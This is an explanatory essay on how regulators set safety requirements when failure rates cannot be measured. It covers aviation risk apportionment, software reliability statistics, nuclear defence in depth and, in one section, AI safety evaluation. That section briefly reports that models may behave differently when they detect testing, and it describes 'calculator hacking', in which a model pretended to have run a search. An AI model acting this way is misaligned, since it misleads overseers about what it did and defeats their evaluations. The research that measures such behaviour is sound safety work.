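# Prescribing safeguards instead of dividing a risk target when failure rates cannot be measured

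## Risk budgets and the alternative of prescribed safeguards

A risk budget is a stated limit on the total expected frequency of a harm. For example, under *RA1230 Issue 6* from Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA), all technical faults combined should destroy an aircraft no more than once in a million flying hours. An engineer designing one hydraulic pump cannot tell from a limit on the whole aircraft how reliable the pump must be, so regulators divide the total into shares, one for each hazard source. This is called apportionment. A hazard source is anything regulators count separately as a possible cause of the harm, such as a component, a chemical plant, a laboratory or an AI model.

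Apportionment uses failure rates, which are the expected number of failures per hour, per year or per demand (the last suits equipment that mostly sits idle, like a fire extinguisher). Rates are easiest to estimate for random failures, meaning physical breakdowns such as wear. If 2,000 similar pumps run for 5,000 hours each and ten of them break, the estimate is ten failures in ten million hours, or one per million hours. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, and every copy of the product has the same mistake. Two thousand copies of a faulty program, given the same input in the same state, will all fail or all work, so an engineer learns far less from counting copies.

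When nobody can estimate the failure rates, many regulators stop assigning each source of risk a numerical share of the risk target. Instead, they mandate a safeguard, which is a design feature, control or practice that the source must have whatever its estimated risk. Civil aviation uses both methods.

### One in a billion

Aviation's best-known share is 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that failures or errors cause, and a catastrophic one kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft. The figure dates back to the certification of Concorde. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular on how manufacturers can comply with its rule on aircraft systems, gives the figure's history.

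The British Civil Aviation Authority started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. For a sense of scale, the International Federation of Airworthiness points out that a person who lives to 100 lives for roughly 876,000 hours, so the rate comes to about one accident in a long lifetime spent wholly in the air. The authority then estimated, roughly, that 10 per cent of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems. It reasoned that systems on the new aircraft should do no worse, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all of them together. Checking an aircraft against that total would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, and the authority found this impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal part:

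- all systems together: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour
- each catastrophic failure condition: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values ever since. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the same derivation in its guidance to *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and nearby rules, but says more plainly that the figure of one hundred conditions is "assumed, arbitrarily". Its reason is the same as the British one, that nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until someone has analysed all the systems together numerically.

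Using an assumed count means that no one has to add up the probabilities, but an aircraft can then exceed the total budget without failing any individual check. If it had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the budget, and all 300 would pass. The limit for a single condition can also make the risk look smaller than the total does. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a given condition would be expected to occur 0.09 times over the life of the fleet, which fits the official phrase for this level, "extremely improbable". A hundred such conditions would be expected to produce nine occurrences in total.

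Actual conditions may fall well below their limits, so nine is the maximum under the assumed count, not a forecast. The FAA warns against treating the numbers as accident-rate goals. It applies them only to hazards it calls "statistically controllable", and it justifies keeping the Concorde values by citing the acceptable service record of aircraft built under both those values and the qualitative rules. The European rule likewise tests each condition but not the sum. Civil aviation has mostly kept only the per-condition limit that came from dividing the risk budget.

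### Dividing the share again

Designers divide the 10⁻⁹ target further. The rules forbid designs in which a single failure is catastrophic, so a catastrophic condition typically requires two failures. These cases are harder to handle when the first failure stays hidden. Suppose a standby pump has seized and no warning light shows it. The aircraft may fly normally for months until the main pump fails too.

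The chance that the hidden failure is present is approximately its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks. The FAA wants that product held to 1/1000. If the second failure then has a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the pair comes out at the required figure:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ per hour = 10⁻⁹ per hour

A designer can trade one factor against the other. If the main pump fails ten times as often, at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance of a hidden failure must fall to 10⁻⁴, for instance through checks ten times as frequent. But the rule caps each factor as well as the product. The chance of the hidden failure can be at most 1/1000, and the remaining risk once that failure is present can be at most about 10⁻⁵ per hour. A design at both caps would reach 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit of 10⁻⁹ on the product.

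A worked example in the circular shows that a pair of failures can meet the share and still violate the caps. A hidden failure has a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can persist for 1,000 hours, so its probability is 4 × 10⁻³. The failure that would complete the catastrophe has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Their product is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, well within the share, but the FAA still marks the pair as non-compliant because the hidden failure's probability exceeds 1/1000. Checking for the hidden failure every 250 hours would make the pair compliant.

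Multiplying the two failure probabilities assumes that the failures are independent. If one fluid leak can disable both pumps, the product is not the probability of losing both. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

### What the arithmetic needs

Numerical apportionment has four requirements:

- a known total to divide
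- hazard sources that somebody can count
- a failure rate for each source that somebody can estimate
- a rule for combining the rates

Aviation meets these requirements unevenly. Its total came from accident experience and a rough guess at the share of accidents caused by aircraft systems. Its count of failure conditions is an assumption. It combines rates by ordinary probability, adding them where any one of several events would cause the harm and multiplying them where independent events must occur together. The rates are imprecise even for hardware. The FAA acknowledges that component data are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates, and it accepts a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

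A risk budget can still be useful when its inputs are quite inaccurate. A wrong count changes every share by the same factor, and a regulator can correct it later. A manufacturer can still compare its estimated failure rate with its share, even if the estimate is off by a factor of three. Having no estimate is worse, because the manufacturer then has nothing to compare with its share, however carefully the regulator calculated it.

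The FAA faces that loss several times in the same circular. It considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to errors by flight crews or mechanics. It accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so it relies on a disciplined development process to catch design mistakes. The clearest case is cabin evacuation equipment and emergency lighting. So many things can lead to an evacuation that the FAA could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer might demonstrate compliance with the probability rule. It exempted this equipment from the rule and required particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. EASA made the same exemption and calls the substitute "more practical".

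### Outcomes, means and plans

Prescribing features is one of three broad ways to regulate. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes them by the stage of a firm's activity at which the regulator intervenes.

A regulator can intervene at the output stage by setting a required result and letting the firm decide how to achieve it. This is usually called performance-based regulation, and *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces the idea back to the Code of Hammurabi. A numerical share of a risk budget is a requirement of this kind. The regulator can instead intervene at the action stage by prescribing the means, such as a type of valve or a procedure. A third option is to intervene at the planning stage by requiring the firm to study its own hazards, choose controls and justify them, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

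Food safety is their clearest example of required planning. American inspectors had long checked carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at every stage of production and the points where they could control them. The processor sets a limit for each point, monitors it, corrects any breach and keeps records. The department can inspect the plan but need not approve it in advance. American rules on chemical accidents, written after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people, have a similar structure. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is weaker because it requires firms to write a plan for using less of them but not to carry it out.

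Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right approach depends on how easily the regulator can assess the output it cares about and how similar the regulated firms are, both to one another and over time. If the output is easy to assess, an outcome rule is workable and will generally cost less than prescribed means, because each firm can look for its own cheapest solution. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, prescribed means are workable, because one good solution will serve nearly all of them. Where the output is hard to assess and the firms differ, both approaches work poorly and the case for required planning is strongest.

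The case for requiring firms to plan is that they usually know more than the regulator about what their own operations do and how to change them. But they don't have enough reason to spend money on a public goal or to share what they know, so a planning rule can produce either good plans or paperwork that changes little. The two authors add that the scheme can't be applied mechanically, because required planning may sometimes work better than prescribed technology even in a uniform industry.

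On their account, an output counts as assessable if the regulator can project it accurately from something else, as it can project carbon dioxide emissions from the inputs that produce them. Aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is also a projection. Manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough for the failures to be counted, because they do not observe an aircraft type for a billion hours before certification. Without those part rates, the regulator could not use an outcome rule. Under this scheme, it would then have to prescribe means if the sources are alike and require planning if they are not.

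### Disasters too rare to count

Outputs are hard to assess when disasters are rare, even if everyone agrees on what the output is, because changes in risk seldom show up in incident data. A US National Academies committee that included Coglianese studied this problem for the American pipeline regulator in the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). After a long period without accidents, a regulator may wrongly conclude that its rules work, and a single catastrophe may discredit effective rules.

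The committee used offshore drilling as an example. The American rules were a large collection of narrow technical requirements, and many observers presumed they were working well until April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. Investigators criticised the rules for dealing with risk factors one at a time and missing the dangers that arise when equipment and people interact. The government then also required each operator to run its own safety management system, but the committee found it difficult to say whether this has reduced the risk.

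The Transportation Research Board committee sorted such rules by whether they prescribe means or ends, and by whether they apply to one contributor to the harm (micro) or to the harm as a whole (macro). In these terms, aviation's 10⁻⁷ target for all systems is a macro-level end, and its 10⁻⁹ target for each failure condition is a micro-level end. A required safety management system is a macro-level means. Regulators often call such systems "performance-based", but the committee considers this a mistake because a firm can comply fully without showing any particular safety result. The requirements are based on the assumption that steady attention to hazards reduces the chance of disaster, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically".

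When outcome data are unavailable, the committee would have regulators choose between narrow prescriptions and management systems on qualitative grounds. Narrow prescriptions suit risks that are well understood, common to most firms and treatable in the same way everywhere. Management systems suit risks that are specific to a site or arise from interactions, if the regulator can audit the systems and the firms are competent to run them. Near-miss records can help a regulator monitor conditions, but they may correlate too weakly with major accidents to support an enforceable limit.

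The committee also treats the level of safety as a separate decision from the type of rule. A regulator that wants to cut a risk by 90 per cent can prescribe technology it expects to do so, or it can set the limit and leave the means open. The two decisions are logically separate, but prescribing technology to meet a target requires an estimate of how much the technology reduces the frequency of the harm, and that estimate is missing for the rarest disasters. The regulator can still set a 90 per cent target for them, but it cannot tell which set of safeguards would meet it and must choose the safeguards on some other basis.

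## Why some failure rates cannot be measured

A system that passes a long test without failing may still fail later, so a clean record can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. How low that limit goes depends on the length of the test. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Statisticians commonly look for the rate at which a record that clean would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

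- e^(−λt) = 0.05
- λt = ln 20 ≈ 3
- λ ≈ 3/t

A thousand failure-free hours give a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.003 failures per hour, or one failure in about 333 hours. Lowering the bound to aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is more than 300,000 years for a single copy. Running many copies at once helps, but not enough. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies 90 million hours in its whole life. If a given failure never occurred in that time, the bound on its rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 33 times the limit, and we would have that bound only after the aircraft had retired.

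Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, did the same sum for IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The standard grades each safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high, by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). For functions that run continuously, the requirements are:

| Level | Failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | Years for one copy, at 95% |
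|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |

IEC 61508 applies these limits to the whole safety function and sets none for the software alone, because it classes software failures as systematic. Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a program that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive. Software therefore still has a failure rate in service. The same statistics apply to software as to pumps, but software engineers don't have a supply of parts that break often enough to count.

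Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long a tester would wait to see a very reliable system fail once. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the expected wait with one copy on test is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, it is 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, and a single failure is too little data for a good estimate anyway.

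Littlewood and Strigini found a similar limit in 1993. They showed that if every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving a further t hours. It therefore has only a 50:50 chance of running for another t₀ hours. To support a claim of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, the system must first run for about 10 billion hours without failing, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's.

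An engineer who already has good reason to expect a low failure rate can claim more from a shorter test, but the claim then depends mostly on that prior reason. Such judgements are sometimes right. Littlewood notes that the service records of recent airliners bore out their makers' earlier claims, but that equally competent engineers lost the Ariane 5 rocket. Years of use can eventually show that a piece of software is extremely reliable, but a regulator has to decide before those years have passed.

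### Why debugging does not shorten the test

Testers fix bugs as they find them, so a program usually fails less often as testing goes on. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this improvement and extend it to estimate how often the latest version fails. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program called A1, from an earlier experiment. A1 failed on 98 per cent of inputs with one bug removed and on about 0.08 per cent with six removed. Each removal cut the failure rate roughly fourfold, so the rates lay fairly near a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

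A flight control system that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour mission. To keep the chance of failure during the mission to 10⁻⁹, it must fail on no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. The fitted line reaches that rate once testers have removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would appear only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so at a tenth of a second per input, testers would wait about 340,000 years for it. For five other programs, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that the line stays straight for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

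Progress slows because testers tend to find the most active bugs first. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up once in roughly 5,000 years. A program with a thousand such faults would fail about once in five years, and removing any one of them would hardly change that. A repair can also introduce a new bug, possibly a worse one, though most growth models assume it doesn't. In Littlewood's view, the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only its failure-free running since the last repair. The 3/t bound then applies again, with t measured from that repair.

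Nor can engineers get round the problem by combining several separately written programs, unless they can show that the programs fail independently.

### Where testing does work

Testing takes less time if a system receives inputs rarely in service and testers can supply them quickly. Butler and Finelli kept the one-in-a-billion target and a test time of a tenth of a second per input, and varied only how often the system receives an input in normal use. At ten inputs a second, the expected test time is 1.14 million years. It falls to 32 years at one input an hour, 16 months at one a day, and 16 days at one a month. They considered these figures optimistic, since slow systems usually need longer to process each input and somebody has to check each answer.

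Emergency protection software comes closest to this favourable case. It acts only on demand, and the IEC 61508 limits for such functions run from one failure in ten demands at SIL 1 to one in 10,000 at SIL 4. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that software meets a limit of one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 failure-free demands, and a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. A test rig can supply that many. Engineers ran a test of this kind on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, but only after the plant had its licence. The licensing evidence consisted of other tests, code analysis and information about how the programmers had worked. Assessors agreed that it supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, not the one in 10,000 originally required. When the safety case for the whole plant was re-examined, the weaker figure proved to be enough.

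Mathematical proof can also reduce the testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) starts from the same 3 billion failure-free runs needed to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. If a proof covers all inputs except a group that makes up a thousandth of normal use, testers need to sample only that group, and 3 million runs are enough. This reduction depends on knowing how often inputs from that group occur in service. It also depends on a correct specification, because a program that matches a wrong one can still fail.

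### Four obstacles to measurement

The calculations so far cover only the rarity of failures, in an otherwise ideal test. A failure rate can also be hard to measure because test conditions differ from real use, the system changes before enough data accumulate, or an adversary adapts.

Ladkin describes a client who wants to use an existing operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of 100 million failure-free hours, more than three times what the table requires. The logs support the claim only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past inputs. But an operating system receives a long sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown, and that sequence will probably never recur. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, could not see how anyone would show in practice that the distributions match. They also describe software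 whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite positioning. It soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

In another of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it routinely fails at its normal job. That combination may never occur in years of logs, but an insider who knows it can make the software fail almost continually. The logged failure rate describes only ordinary use, which an attacker has no reason to imitate.

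The obstacles fall unevenly on different hazard sources:

| Obstacle | Hardware parts | Software | Pathogens | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Seldom, since many parts fail often enough to count | Yes, at the limits aviation uses | Yes, for outbreaks from any one laboratory | Yes for catastrophes, no for common bad answers |
| Unlike real use | Partly, as wear on a test bench can differ from wear in service | Yes | Yes, since nobody can release a dangerous pathogen to count infections | Yes |
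| Change | Little, while the design stays the same | With every repair or update | Through mutation and laboratory modification | With every new model |
| Adversary | Only where sabotage is a concern | Where attackers can reach it | In deliberate attacks, not in accidents | Yes, for misuse |

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, observe that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, since twenty years without an attack would give 3/20, or 0.15 attacks a year, which is about one every seven years. It would also apply to the future only if attackers' means and motives stayed the same.

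### Counting bad answers from AI models

How much of this applies to AI depends on what the evaluator is counting. The number of unsafe answers per thousand prompts can be measured, because prompts are easy to produce in large numbers and a person or another model can grade each reply. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the 3/t rule to a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a public set called AdvBench. If the model gives no harmful answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57 per cent. Such a result is useful evidence about common failures, but it is still consistent with up to 5,700 harmful answers per million such prompts.

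Kaur also calculated how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind when comparing a failure rate with half that rate. If the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, 520 clean answers shift the odds nearly fourteenfold towards the lower rate. If they are 1 in 100,000 and half that, 520 clean answers shift the odds by about 0.3 per cent. Even 100,000 clean answers cannot halve the odds of the higher rate once that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

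A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones would do better. If a team of skilled attackers would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time, one failed attempt by that team would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark where the rate in question is one in 1,000. But these success rates are hypothetical, and an evaluator would need to know the real ones to use the method.

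Angell, Singhal and colleagues tried to estimate rare behaviour from fewer samples in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. If the altered model was 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, they counted that answer as a hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would most likely include no harmful answers at that rate.

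Innocent rephrasing of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the failure rate in actual use. The results also depend on an automated judge of what counts as harmful, and they come from models small enough for the researchers to alter.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated across prompts instead. They measured the probability of a bad answer for each prompt and found that the highest probability in a set rises along a predictable curve as the set grows. They fitted the curve to the ten worst prompts in a small set and extended it to a larger one. Their misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time.

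The team, mostly at Anthropic, extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to the billions of queries that models receive in use, but generating that many to check would have cost too much. The experiments also did not vary the kind of prompt, and their adversaries did not adapt. They therefore address rarity but not the other three obstacles.

OpenAI researchers have gone furthest in checking forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), they took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as the forecast, then measured the rate after release with the same automated graders. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts were generally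 within a factor of two to five of the measured rates.

The method makes tests more like real use, which matters because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. A detector classified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of real conversations. It classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

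The worst forecast for the newest model, GPT-5.4, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers can reduce. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. Where rates had changed by half or more, the simulation was more accurate in eight of eleven cases.

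None of this can measure the rarest failures. The researchers acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked. The data came from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, so the record for any one model covers only months.

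### Estimating catastrophes

A limit on catastrophes per model-year (one model in service for one year) would be much harder to check. Suppose 50 advanced models each ran for a year without causing a catastrophe. The 3/t bound would be 3/50, or 6 per cent per model-year. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 model-years without one. The calculation also treats all the models as copies of one system, although the record of weaker models is little evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

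For a model's output to lead to catastrophe, someone also has to attempt an attack, the other steps have to succeed, and the defences have to fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) covers part of that chain by giving statistical bounds on the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task within a set number of attempts. Those bounds hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, and different assumptions can change them substantially.

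Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, propose to estimate the whole chain by picking a scenario and multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They first estimate these for attackers without AI. Experts then judge how each quantity would change if the attackers had a model with a given score on a capability test. A computer simulation combines the estimates into a range for annual damage.

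The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in one scenario. For the rest, the team used language models to simulate experts, with one human checking for implausible values. The simulated experts agreed closely with the humans about probabilities but less well about quantities, such as the number of attackers, for which they often predicted smaller increases. The capability scores came from two cybersecurity benchmarks.

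The team does not yet recommend using the exact figures for decisions, but it argues for publishing them because people can notice when a number is wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and actual losses do not change, the team has to revise the model, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm would be consistent with almost any outcome. Experts who disagree about the total can also trace their disagreement to a particular step, and evaluators can direct new tests at the most uncertain step. The researchers point out that nuclear power and aviation gradually moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment for similar reasons.

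These reasons to make estimates hold even if the first estimates are poor. But correcting a poor estimate requires data on actual harm, and those data are scarcest for the most severe harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that loss of control over an AI system has no relevant historical record, and warns that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. Cybercrime does produce regular losses to compare with a forecast, but Murray and colleagues expect it to be hard to tell which model caused a change, because AI capabilities and attacks are both changing quickly.

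Their method also probably understates the total where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, since the experts estimate averages. The team wanted a figure for total risk to compare with a tolerable level, but the method does not produce one, because a credible scenario needed so much detail that the team could cover only a selection of scenarios.

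## Choosing requirements for a source without knowing its failure rate

A regulator that cannot estimate how often something fails may still be able to work out what would happen if it did. Several industries base their requirements on those consequences. The simplest approach is to assume the failure happens and require a design that survives it.

### Assuming that the failure happens

Aviation's fail-safe rule, as described in the FAA's circular, requires a designer to assume that any single element, component or connection fails during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic. The designer traces the effects of each failure in turn through the aircraft and changes the design if they would be catastrophic. The designer might add a backup, move two systems apart so that one fire cannot reach both, or add a warning that gives the crew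 time to act. The FAA expects most designs to need more than one such measure.

Wheel brakes, for example, can fail on a long dry runway or a short wet one, and the circumstances vary so much that the FAA considers the outcome and frequency of these failures indeterminate. It therefore limits the effect of a failure. No single brake failure may more than double the distance the aircraft needs to stop. A manufacturer can check this without knowing how often brakes fail.

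The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced person would conclude they will not happen. But it forbids manufacturers to use probabilistic methods to make that case, so they can't qualify for the exception by calculating a very low failure rate, which is the kind of claim that testing is least able to check.

American nuclear regulation has a similar rule, the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still work after any one of its components fails. For emergency core cooling, designers assume that a pipe has broken, the plant has lost outside power, and whichever single component failure would do the most damage has also occurred. A plant that needs one cooling pump therefore has at least two, with separate power supplies.

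The criterion does not take the pumps' failure rate into account. If each pump fails once in 100 demands, and the two fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000 demands. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, both will fail once in a million. Both pairs meet the criterion, although the first is a hundred times as likely to fail as the second. The criterion sets how many failures a system must survive, but the risk still depends on how reliable its parts are.

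### How many layers are enough

While the single-failure criterion applies within one safety system, defence in depth applies to the whole plant and means providing successive protections in case earlier ones fail. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) traces the idea to the trenches of the First World War and its use in nuclear safety to the 1950s. In 1967 an official of the predecessor to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described three lines of defence to Congress. Good design and construction would prevent accidents from starting, safety systems would stop small accidents from growing, and a last set of systems would limit the escape of radioactive material.

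In a paper attached to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), Sorensen and three colleagues described two views of how much protection a plant needs. A structuralist asks, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?", and adds protection until there is a reasonable balance between preventing accidents and limiting their effects. A structuralist also requires some protections, such as a containment building and an emergency plan, however unlikely they are to be needed. A rationalist starts from numerical limits, estimates the plant's risk, and then adds protection to make up for the estimate's omissions and possible errors.

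The two views can lead to different plant designs. Suppose the limit on large, early releases of radioactive material is 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and an analysis finds that core damage would occur less often than that. The plant would meet the limit even if every instance of core damage led to such a release. A rationalist might therefore approve it without a containment building, a possibility the committee acknowledged. A structuralist would still require the building in case the analysis was wrong.

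Sorensen and colleagues thought the structuralist approach had served safety well, but found that it had imposed some unnecessary burdens and missed some important accident sequences, which came to light only when analysts modelled whole plants. In one such sequence, high-pressure coolant escapes through a low-pressure system connected to the reactor. They expected the rationalist view to provide the stronger theoretical basis eventually, but for the time being they proposed keeping the main lines of defence on structuralist grounds and using risk analysis to decide the details. They conceded that neither view includes a reliable test of when there is enough protection. Under both, knowledgeable people discuss the risks and agree on what to provide.

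The committee used fire as its example. Risk analyses of the time relied partly on subjective guesses to estimate how often fires would damage critical cables, and they left out the effects of smoke. The committee would address the doubtful cable estimate with strict controls and regular inspections in the critical places, and the omission of smoke with smoke barriers. Since nobody could calculate how much these measures reduced the risk, the committee accepted that regulators would have to prescribe how much protection was enough.

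### When the backup has the same bug

Redundant safety channels in a nuclear plant may all run the same software, so one bug can disable them all at once. This is an example of a common-cause failure. According to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), engineers can fully test only a few simple digital control systems, and the likelihood of common-cause failures "cannot be predicted through traditional design analysis methods".

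The NRC nevertheless treats software common-cause failures as less likely than ordinary single failures. It expects single failures to happen during a plant's life, so the basic design has to allow for them. It judges software common-cause failures too unlikely for full consideration in the design, and lets applicants analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones. A judgement about probability therefore still affects how strict the requirement is, even though nobody has an estimate.

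Under the NRC's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023), an applicant assumes that each potential common-cause failure has happened and works out how it would affect the plant. The applicant must show that the design can reasonably prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that the failure adds little risk. If the applicant cannot show this, the plant needs a diverse backup, one unlikely to have the same defect. For instance, if a bug stops the software from shutting down the reactor, a different kind of system could do it, or an operator could if there is enough time. The control room must normally also have separate displays and manual controls for the most critical safety functions.

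The option of showing that a failure adds little risk came from *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022), in which NRC staff asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk assessments to justify their level of protection, even with no diverse automatic backup. This is easiest where a failure could do little harm, because even a pessimistic failure rate then implies a small risk. For more serious failures, the applicant needs a credible rate. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) still lists common-cause failures and robust reliability estimates among the challenges of digital controls.

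Even so, the NRC is moving further from fixed prescriptions. In July 2026 it proposed a rule that would offer risk-informed alternatives to existing requirements and let plants depart from the general design criteria without a formal exemption (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). In November it also proposed deleting wording that seemed to stop plants from installing digital reactor protection systems under the ordinary process for changes without prior approval (Headwaters Wire, *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance*, 2026).

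### Grading by severity

Assuming that a system will fail helps engineers decide whether it needs a backup, but not how rigorously to develop the software in the system or its backup. In aviation, the required rigour depends on how severe the effects of a failure would be. Each function gets a development assurance level (DAL), from A, the most rigorous, to E.

Early in a project, the manufacturer lists the aircraft's functions and asks what would happen if each one stopped working or worked wrongly. Wrong behaviour is often more dangerous than none, as Rushby points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). Engineers then classify the effect. The classification determines the level, and the level determines how many objectives the software team must meet. The counts below come from DO-178B, the industry guidelines Rushby describes, which DO-178C has since replaced.

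| Worst effect of failure | Permitted frequency per flight hour | DAL | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious injury or death for a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, or a significant increase in crew workload | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
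| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ | D | 28 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

The objectives include planning, reviewing requirements, testing and tracking every change. At the higher levels, people outside the development team must carry out more of the checks. After level E, the number of objectives increases most from D to C. Level A has only one more objective than B, which concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the code.

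Suppose a program deploys a brake only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system. At level C, the tests must run every statement. One test with both conditions true will run the statement that deploys the brake. At level B, the tests must also make each decision come out both true and false, so they need a second test in which the brake does not deploy. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. A decision with eight conditions needs at least nine tests of this kind, compared with 256 to test every combination.

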